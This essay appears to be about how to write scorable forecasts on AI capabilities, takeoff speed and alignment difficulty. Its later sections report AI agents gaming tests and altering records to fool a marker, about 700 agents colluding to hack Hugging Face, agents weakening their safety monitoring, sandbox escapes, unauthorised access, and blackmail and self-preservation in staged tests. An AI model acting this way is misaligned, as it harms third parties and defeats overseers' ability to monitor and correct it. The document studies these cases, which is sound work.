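Long horizons are hard to measure because there are few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people at least eight hours. It had timed people on only five of those 31, and none of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot* noted that an earlier version of the collection had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the best models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's measured horizon considerably. METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

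Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also noisy. METR thinks about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which inflates the best models' time horizons.

The fitted curve can lower a model's estimated time horizon when its results improve. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When it altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. Failures on short tasks flatten the whole curve, which moves the point where it crosses 50% toward longer tasks. Removing the publicly available tasks instead reduced the estimate to just over 7 hours.

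Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, ran into this uncertainty. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she thought this forecast was much too low because Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covered the whole range between her 20th and 80th percentiles.

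Growth rates are safer to forecast than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but moved the doubling time by less than 10%. Doubling every horizon estimate, for example, leaves the doubling time unchanged. However, some doublings may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that tasks become hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

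### When the measure fails first

A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a test of expert questions on which the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. A prediction made in early 2025 that a model would pass 50% by 2030 would therefore have come true years early, and the test has little room left to measure progress in the remaining years. It is safer to predict when a system will pass each of several thresholds, with the highest well beyond the current trend.

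Some benchmarks change while a forecast is still open. Humanity's Last Exam now has a refined version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, and a score on either version can't settle a claim about the other. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year that AI Digest's forecasters were predicting. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI corrected the year's best OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error.

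METR's January revision, Time Horizon 1.1, raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214. A forecast that GPT-5 would reach three hours would have been wrong under the old version and right under the new one. The revision also cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth over a year from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

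The hardest failure to spot is a score that keeps rising after it stops measuring the ability people care about. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. But METR also had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Newer models have improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. OpenAI likewise reported that its models did worse on real work from employees than on METR's original tasks.

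Productivity would be a more direct measure, but the evidence on it conflicts. The AI Futures Project compared METR's trial, which found that AI tools slowed programmers down, with a later survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. The tools had improved in between, but METR timed people at work while Anthropic asked staff for their opinions, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from better tools.

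In November, METR estimated a twofold acceleration in AI R&D at Anthropic, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An outsider could not use the assessment to resolve a claim that progress had doubled.

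### One claim, clause by clause

Here is an invented claim that tries to avoid these problems.

> There is a 55% chance that, by the end of December 31, 2027 (UTC), an AI system on public sale will complete at least 32 of 40 software projects on its first attempt and without human help. METR will choose the projects by June 30, 2027 and keep them private. Each project must have taken a paid professional new to the code 80 to 160 hours. A project counts as complete only if two reviewers, who do not know whether a person or an AI did the work, both accept it as ready to use. Each company may enter one system. The claim is void if METR has not published the results by March 31, 2028.

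The claim is about software projects because a resolver can examine finished software, whereas people would disagree about what counts as "most" in "AI will do most intellectual work." Limiting the claim to publicly sold systems lets outsiders test them, but it excludes systems that companies keep private. Counting finished projects requires no fitted curve, so the resolver doesn't have to decide how to score an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

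The project length and success rate make the outcome uncertain. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon will be about 13 times longer by the end of 2027, or roughly 500 hours. Requiring success on half of a set of week-long projects would therefore add almost nothing to what people already expect. Success on four-fifths of projects lasting two to four weeks is harder to predict, because the 80% horizon can be many times shorter than the 50% horizon.

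METR fixes the projects in advance so that a later revision can't change the result, and keeps them private so that companies can't train on them. Blind reviewers check the software because it can pass automatic tests and still be useless to the person who asked for it.

Limiting the number of attempts matters because each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A system that succeeds on 70% of such projects has about an 11% chance of completing at least 32 of 40. If ten such systems entered and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is about 69%. Allowing only one entry per company reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

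The last clause gives METR three months to finish marking and prevents a sceptic from winning because nobody ran the test. METR would have to agree to these terms beforehand, and somebody would have to pay for the work. If one person completes each project, at an average of 120 hours per project, the full set takes 4,800 hours of professional work.

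## Claims about AI takeoff

A test on 40 software projects can show what AI systems can do at the end of 2027, but not how quickly they will go from there to abilities far beyond any person's. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about that speed in 2008. Hanson expected a transition lasting decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky thought it could take anything from a few hours to a few years. In 2018 Paul Christiano, whose view is closer to Hanson's, proposed a way to measure the speed in his essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled over a one-year interval, which he called a slow takeoff. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast.

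### Doubling in four years or in one

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which means growth of roughly 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. Defining takeoff speed by doubling times requires no date and no agreement on what counts as human-level AI. Takeoff speed also affects how much warning people would get, because in a slow takeoff governments and companies would see the economy changing and could test weaker systems before dangerous ones arrived.

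If a takeoff counts as slow when output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year, the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise, a very abrupt takeoff can count as slow. Suppose output grows by 3% a year until some New Year's Day and by 100% a year from then on. The first one-year doubling takes twelve months, but after about ten and a half months output is already twice what it was four years earlier, so a four-year doubling finishes first.

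Even then, the definition oddly counts some takeoffs as fast when people would have had two years of extraordinary growth as warning. For example, if annual growth is 3%, 3%, 10%, 30% and then 100%, output will have risen by only 52% in the four years before the year it doubles.

The question also resolves late. A four-year doubling that began on January 1, 2027 would finish at the end of 2030, and the output figures would come out months later. The question can resolve as a fast takeoff only after output has doubled in a year, when AI may already have transformed or ended the world. If neither doubling happens, the question never resolves, so it needs an end date.

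Growth over the past few years already partly determines whether a takeoff would count as slow. For a takeoff with a one-year doubling beginning at the start of 2028 to qualify, output would have to double between the start of 2024 and the end of 2027. After three years of about 3% growth, that would require 83% growth in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If events moved that fast and output soon followed, they would count against his own prediction of a slow takeoff, which he gave about a two-in-three chance.

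Output statistics are uncertain too. Growth of 18% a year for four years raises output by 94%, and growth of 19% slightly more than doubles it, so revising annual growth by one percentage point could change whether output counts as having doubled. Revisions to a single country's figures can be much larger. In 2014 Nigeria's statisticians raised their estimate of the country's 2013 output by 89% after updating the base year and counting industries that the old figures had largely missed. World totals also depend on whether economists convert currencies at market rates or by what the money buys in each country. A scorable claim would name one inflation-adjusted series and say which edition counts, such as the one available two years after the interval ends.

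### Yudkowsky's objection

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky comments on the essay line by line. He was willing to use Christiano's definition, and wrote that if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as a one-year doubling, then no four-year doubling will come before it. But he thought the definition misrepresented his view. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead", without ever reaching 3,000%.

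He expected so little change in output beforehand for several reasons. Regulation and custom slow down much of the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes far longer, and AI systems that could build houses cheaply would still need permission. An AI would also wait to act until it could hide all of its plans from its operators, not just 95% of them. Finally, small technical differences can have enormous effects. For example, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if its multiplication factor is 0.999 but grows if it is 1.001.

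If he is right about this, a takeoff can count as fast or slow under the output definition for the wrong reason. AI systems might improve steadily for ten years, with plenty of warning, while regulators kept them out of hospitals and building sites. Output could then stay on trend until the end, and the takeoff would count as fast. Yudkowsky also imagined the reverse, in which a language model persuades several countries to open their borders and allow more housing, world output doubles in four years, and then a real AGI arrives and kills everyone. Christiano would be right about output, but Yudkowsky thought this would make no difference to the danger.

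Christiano's response to a similar objection, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, was that if Yudkowsky thought money and benchmarks were the wrong measures, he could propose another, and Christiano would predict gradual change in that too. This seems fair, because although output may be a poor measure of what AI systems can do, a forecaster who rejects every proposed measure needs to supply one.

Despite its faults, the definition would clearly separate Yudkowsky's forecast from Christiano's. Yudkowsky called his side of the question "massively overdetermined" but gave no number. If he meant a 95% chance of a fast takeoff, compared with Christiano's one in three, a slow takeoff would favour Christiano's forecast by about 13 to 1, and a fast one would favour Yudkowsky's by almost 3 to 1. Forecasters on Metaculus gave slow takeoff a 69% chance, down about four points from before the debate.

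### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted a bet that would resolve sooner, but they expected much the same trends until shortly before the catastrophe. For example, Christiano suggested he would give a 25% chance to four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. He admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world ended. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

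In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a question they disagreed on about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for school students. Christiano restated the terms early the next year. The question was whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge for AI researchers. Christiano said 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, and Christiano said he would treat that as exactly 16%. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem.

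In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold, and Google DeepMind soon reported the same score. One reader thought OpenAI's announcement did not yet meet the standard of the bet. Another thought it did, because Yudkowsky had predicted only the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", an easier condition to meet than the full terms of the challenge. A Manifold market on the question jumped to 93%. The wording left room for dispute, but Christiano, who lost the bet, confirmed the result, and the market resolved Yes.

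If Yudkowsky's forecast was 16%, his Brier score is (1 − 0.16)² = 0.706 and Christiano's is (1 − 0.08)² = 0.846. Both are worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. The likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, which would move a reader from even odds between the two forecasts to a two-thirds probability on Yudkowsky's. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano had calculated both updates in advance, but later stopped recommending them because neither man had studied the question carefully.

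Yudkowsky may have lost some credit by saying "at least". If he had believed 40% and said so, the ratio would have been 5 to 1, and the same reader would have moved to 83%. Christiano had invited him to state a higher number for this reason.

The result has much less to do with takeoff. Before the outcome was known, Astral Codex Ten advised readers to move a little towards Yudkowsky if an AI won, but had not worked out how the bet connected to the rest of the debate. The 2-to-1 ratio compares two people's forecasts about mathematics. To learn about takeoff, a reader would need the chance of gold by 2025 if takeoff is fast and the chance if it is slow. If these were 16% and 12%, the result would raise Christiano's chance of a fast takeoff only from one-third to 40%. If they were equal, the result would not change his estimate.

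It was also unclear what a gold medal would show. A former contestant who had served on the jury of a similar competition argued that a program with special solvers for geometry and certain equations could have won gold in 2015, when five of the six problems suited such methods. The 2025 models were general language models, so they didn't win gold this way. But neither solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest, and Christiano had said beforehand that gold without the hardest problems would change his mind less. AI reached gold sooner than he expected, but its progress could still have been gradual.

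### Dates for different milestones

The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones inside AI companies instead of economic output. The first milestone in *AI 2027* was a superhuman coder, which the project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines as an AI that can do the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The model the project published in December 2025 uses a different milestone, the *Automated Coder*, which is reached once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

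In November 2026 the headline milestone changed again, to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland and colleagues define this roughly as when a company would rather have only automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. The table gives median dates, except in the last row. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
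|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | Early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Only the three middle rows are directly comparable. Between December and August, both men moved their forecasts for the Automated Coder about two years earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change partly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

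For August, Lifland and colleagues added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up, assumed that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and put the Automated Coder at a twentyfold speed-up. The quantity that doubles must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the project derived from surveys of Anthropic staff, the date would be November 2027.

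Comparing the other rows at face value is misleading. Kokotajlo's forecast lengthened during 2025 by more than the listed change from 2028 to late 2029, because the first date is for a harder milestone than the second. Between August and November 2026, his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved at least a year closer, although his listed date hardly changed. In August he had given that milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but by November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

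A reader of the December model told the AI Futures Project that he trusted it less after the delay from 2027 to 2031. But 2027 was the project's most likely year for AGI, and 2031 was a median date for the Automated Coder. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo told another reader that his own change was more like 2027 to 2029, but that comparison still starts from the scenario's date instead of his median at the time.

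Forecasts also have to share the same assumptions to be comparable. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) assumed no catastrophe, no supply chain disruption, and no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves. In August 2026, the project specified that it bases its dates on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, because it hadn't made this clear before. Some of the earlier dates may therefore have allowed for a political slowdown that the later ones exclude.

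Despite these problems, the project's forecasts are much easier to score than its scenario. In August Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave slightly more than 50%. If it hasn't arrived by then, and nobody has slowed AI down, the result will favour Lifland's forecast over Kokotajlo's by almost 5 to 1. Because the dates came with probabilities, the project would not need to defend itself by saying it was wrong only about timing.

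### Could an outsider tell?

The definition of the Automated Coder describes a choice between AI and human engineers that companies are unlikely to face, because they can use both. Neither layoffs nor their absence would therefore show whether the milestone had been reached. A company might dismiss engineers before the milestone to save money, or keep them long afterwards to satisfy regulators and customers. Asking executives wouldn't help much either, because a company raising money has a reason to exaggerate what its systems can do, and one facing regulation has a reason to understate it.

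METR's investigation of Anthropic shows how hard it is to answer a related question even with inside access. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It measured progress with AECI, an internal index that combines many test results, and estimated that yearly gains had risen from about 15 points to 29 since October 2025, or 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

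METR then guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the central estimate, AI alone would make progress 1.72 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used in their November update. If AI's share were 40%, the figure would be 1.36. Readers can't check the guess because of Anthropic's redactions.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a milestone called "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. The threshold is numerical,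 but nobody outside the company can apply it with confidence.

The Automated Coder milestone would be easier to resolve if METR or another evaluator gave the same sample of real programming tasks to AI working without engineers and to engineers working without AI, then compared the results. In the imagined choice, a company that would rather lose its engineers than its AI must think that AI alone is worth more than engineers alone. The test would require a company's cooperation and some expensive staff time, but the company would not have to lay anyone off.

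### A claim about what happens next

A forecast of when the Automated Coder will arrive is not a forecast of takeoff speed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates when AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He regards METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner and moderate evidence for the acceleration.

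Tadepalli (2026) is more sceptical. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that the findings provide no evidence about the step from automated AI research to AI that beats top experts at everything, because a shortage of data from other fields could delay that step. In November the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that such an AI would arrive before 2028. An author who gave that a 50% chance and a Superhuman AI Researcher a 65% chance would be implying a 77% chance that the broader AI arrives before 2028 if the Superhuman AI Researcher does. Tadepalli disputes this conditional probability more than the date of the first milestone, so it is the figure to ask forecasters for.

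The following invented claim concerns only what happens after coding is automated.

> Every three months from 2027 to 2029, METR will choose 100 programming tasks at random from Anthropic's planned work. AI systems will attempt them without engineers, and Anthropic's engineers will attempt them without AI, with one week for each task. Reviewers will judge the work without knowing which side did it. If the AI systems complete more tasks than the engineers in any of these tests, there is a 40% chance that the AECI score of Anthropic's best internal model will rise by at least 58 points in the twelve months after the first such test. METR will calculate AECI as it did in November 2026 and publish the score within three months. The claim is void if the AI systems never complete more tasks than the engineers in a test, if METR does not publish the score on time, or if Anthropic or a government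 publicly halts Anthropic's training of new models for more than 90 days in those twelve months.

Because of this condition, forecasters get no credit for being right only about when automation would come. The condition will probably be met somewhat after a true Automated Coder exists, because AI systems could work on thousands of tasks at once and the test includes only 100.

The 58 points are twice the recent yearly gain. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development might give a gain that large a 70% chance, while someone who expects shortages of data or computing power to slow it might give it 10%. A gain that large would then favour the first person by 7 to 1, and a smaller one would favour the second by 3 to 1. METR has to keep its method fixed because its own estimates show that different assumptions about the tests can reduce a large estimated acceleration to almost none.

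Anthropic could void the claim by refusing METR access, and might do so if the result looked embarrassing. AECI also consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers. A gain of 58 points might therefore not resolve Tadepalli's objection without a similar test in a field such as law or medicine.

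## Claims about how hard alignment is

A gain of 58 points would show that Anthropic's models were improving faster, but not whether the models shared their developers' aims. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Until such tools exist, claims about alignment will be harder to score than claims about capabilities or takeoff.

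Some claims about alignment are also hard to score because success can look exactly like an unnoticed failure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says it is "very unlikely" that the company's models have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning seriously bad aims that run through a model's behaviour and that nobody has found. Anthropic's staff will find nothing if this is right, but they will also find nothing if it is wrong and the models hide their aims well. A discovery could show the claim to be false, but no observation could show it to be true. The probability is also as vague as those Sherman Kent complained about, since the report calls such misalignment "unlikely" in one part of its supporting arguments and "somewhat unlikely" in another.

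### What "hard" can mean

Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, which is a claim about the chance of failure. Others who call alignment hard mean that it will be expensive, take many years or need many attempts. A safety method that doubled the cost of training but always worked would be hard only because it was expensive. If a cheap method needed twenty years of research, the delay would be harmless if developers waited but could be disastrous if they didn't.

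The chance of disaster depends on how many attempts developers get, as well as on how hard each attempt is. Suppose each attempt to align a powerful system has an independent 50% chance of working. If developers can survive their failures and try five times, the chance that every attempt fails is about 3%. If the first failure is fatal, the chance of disaster is 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares think only one attempt will count, while Barnett and his colleagues expect many. The two sides could agree that each attempt has a 50% chance of working and still give chances of disaster that differ by a factor of sixteen.

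Claims about the difficulty of alignment also need an agreed definition of success. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* considers the goal of avoiding an AI takeover that is "flagrantly contrary to the intentions and interests of human designers/users". A chatbot that flatters people against its developers' wishes would meet that standard, but it isn't aligned in the ordinary sense.

### Ten levels of difficulty

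Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the possible difficulty of alignment to that of projects such as building a steam engine or solving P versus NP, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), Sammy Martin turned this into a more detailed scale. Each level is defined by what would be enough to align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world).

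| Level | What would be enough | What the level predicts about powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding plainly bad goals | It does the commonsense version of what people ask |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback | It learns to be honest and obedient, with some correction |
| 3 | Adding feedback from other AI systems | Human feedback alone misses unusual cases |
| 4 | Oversight of work that people can't judge unaided | It learns to deceive by default, but better feedback prevents this |
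| 5 | AI systems that help to improve the oversight | As at level 4, but people need AI to work out the methods |
| 6 | Tools that inspect its internal workings | It deceives even when feedback on its behaviour is perfect |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems | It learns to evade the inspection tools as well |
| 8 | A theory worked out in advance | Its abilities jump too suddenly for safe experiments |
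| 9 | Replacing deep learning | No change to deep learning makes it safe |
| 10 | Nothing | Nobody can align a superintelligence |

The levels are not evenly spaced, and Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. A person's answer also depends on how capable the aligned system has to be. The alignment researcher Jan Leike and his colleagues think developers need only align a system that can then automate alignment research. Someone with that goal might choose level 4, while someone who wants a method that works on any system, however intelligent, might choose level 8. The two people could still expect the same result from every experiment.

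The scale's most important division comes after level 3. Up to level 3, a system that behaves well under careful testing is probably safe. From level 4, Martin assumes that a system which understands its situation and gets perfect marks from human graders has probably learned to deceive them. People who think alignment is at level 2 and people who think it is at level 6 therefore both expect good behaviour in tests. Even an inadequate technique, if it works at all, will make a system look aligned for a while.

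Someone who believes level 6 can attribute good behaviour to deceit. Bad behaviour should be more informative, but level 2 assumes that developers apply human feedback diligently, so someone who believes level 2 can blame a failure on careless developers.

In 2023 Martin thought GPT-4 probably needed level 2 or 3 techniques and GPT-4.5 might need level 5. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but there is still no agreed test of which level it needed. A follow-up, *How difficult is AI alignment*, sets out to describe what people should expect to see "in the wild" at different levels. Forecasters could score such descriptions if each came with a date and a probability.

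### "Alien drives" or "human drives"

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to develop strange aims, partly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored survival and reproduction, but it produced people who enjoy ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. They expect training to produce equally unpredictable preferences. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could adjust only the genome, while training adjusts every parameter directly, which is closer to how a brain learns. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too.

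People could test this disagreement by using knowledge of how a model was trained to forecast its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. If Barnett is right, those forecasts should do well. Instead, the two sides have argued about six things that had already happened. Yudkowsky and Soares list them in their online appendix and say they fit "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues quote the list and answer that all six fit "human drives" better, but they give no probability assigned in advance to any of the six under either theory.

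Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests, and several models chose to let a person die to save themselves in a hypothetical scenario. Long before these tests, Steve Omohundro had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to preserve itself, but he gave no date or probability. A model might also act this way because it had learned human drives, since people fight to survive too. The result of a staged scenario depends heavily on the choices its designers allow, so a useful forecast would have specified the scenario in advance.

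The third is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on coding tasks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano, Olah and Anthropic's Dario Amodei co-wrote with others, had warned that AI systems might find ways to earn rewards without doing what their designers wanted. People who don't believe AIs have alien drives can also expect this behavior, so the cheating is weak evidence for such drives.

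The fourth is Grok's antisemitic outburst. *AI 2027*, which was written by pessimists, made a dated forecast that such incidents would stop. Barnett and colleagues point out that Hitler was human. His views are common in the writing that models learn from, whereas alien drives would give no particular reason to expect a model to express those views.

The fifth is ChatGPT's extreme flattery after an update. If users rated flattering answers highly and OpenAI trained on those ratings, the model learned what the training rewarded. That fits both Barnett's view that "you do get what you train for" and the pessimists' view that developers don't get what they want.

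The last claim is that chatbots have driven some users to delusion, psychosis or suicide. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so some would have had a breakdown anyway. If one user in 10,000 had one each year, a service with 500 million users would have 50,000 cases a year among them even if it caused none. A forecast would have needed to compare users with similar people who didn't use chatbots.

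The argument is also confused because Yudkowsky and Soares contrast "alien drives" with the idea that "it's easy to make AIs nice", while Barnett and his colleagues contrast them with human drives. The invented probabilities below show what each theory's supporters might have written at the start of 2025.

| Event by the end of 2025 | Alien drives | Human drives | Easy to make AIs nice |
|---|---|---|---|
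| Blackmail and scheming in tests | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Letting someone die in order to survive, in a scenario | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Regular cheating on coding tasks | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| A leading chatbot praises Hitler | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Extreme flattery after an update | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Reports of delusions among users | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If the events were independent, all six would favour alien drives over easy niceness by about 12 to 1, and human drives over alien drives by about 2.5 to 1. On these figures, each side is right about the comparison it chose. If someone chose different figures, both sides could see which probability they disagreed about.

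Evidence that AI systems have human-like drives wouldn't show that they are safe. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AI systems that are morally similar to people, and that harmful behaviour is rare in both. But people have done terrible things when nobody could stop them, and it might be that nobody could ever stop a superintelligence.

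### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not know at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

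Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They looked for ways to cheat and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was marked. An AI classifier identified this motive in the reasoning of 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and a wish to help other agents in 21. Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a human. The agents also worked on altering their own records, apparently to fool the automated marker rather than people.

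A pessimist can point to hundreds of agents cooperating, without instructions, on something they knew was forbidden. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had misunderstood beforehand, including the scale of the attack and the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for one another. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

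An optimist can call the behaviour ordinary cheating on a larger scale. In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents, such as flattery and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). Cotra herself wrote that agents pressured one another "in a very human way", and a commenter suggested that they were simply trying very hard to complete the task. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had in some cases trained agents to collaborate. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, because that was outside their agreed scope.

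A sentence written in January 2026 would have limited this freedom: "By the end of 2026, an AI company will confirm that at least 100 of its agents cooperated, without instructions to do so, in breaking into another organisation's computers." If a pessimist had given that a 10% chance and an optimist 1%, the attack would have favoured the pessimist's view by 10 to 1. If both had given it 5%, the attack would have favoured neither view.

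Cotra later predicted that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, leading agents would "likely be capable" of setting up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. This prediction has a date, but agents could have the ability without using it, or use it without anyone noticing. A better test would be whether agents succeeded in a staged exercise run by an outside evaluator.

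Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" persistence but had no satisfying explanation. A pessimist could describe the same acts as resistance to oversight.

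The number of published cases also rises when a company looks harder or discloses more. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate what motivated the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With a fixed search method, a forecast of next year's number would depend more on how the agents behave.

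A rate can also mislead when its denominator includes situations where the event could not have happened. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, which gives a rate of about one in 120 million. But its first scan flagged only 9.2 million of those transcripts for signs of internet access, which a model would have needed to reach an outside system.

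The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Pessimists will prefer this rate and optimists a lower one from other runs, so a forecast has to specify which runs count.

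The clearest improvement came in November. Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Optimists can say they expected this, because Anthropic mostly fixed a problem it had found, while pessimists can say that the newer model got better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed in October about which of these explained the better behaviour of newer models.

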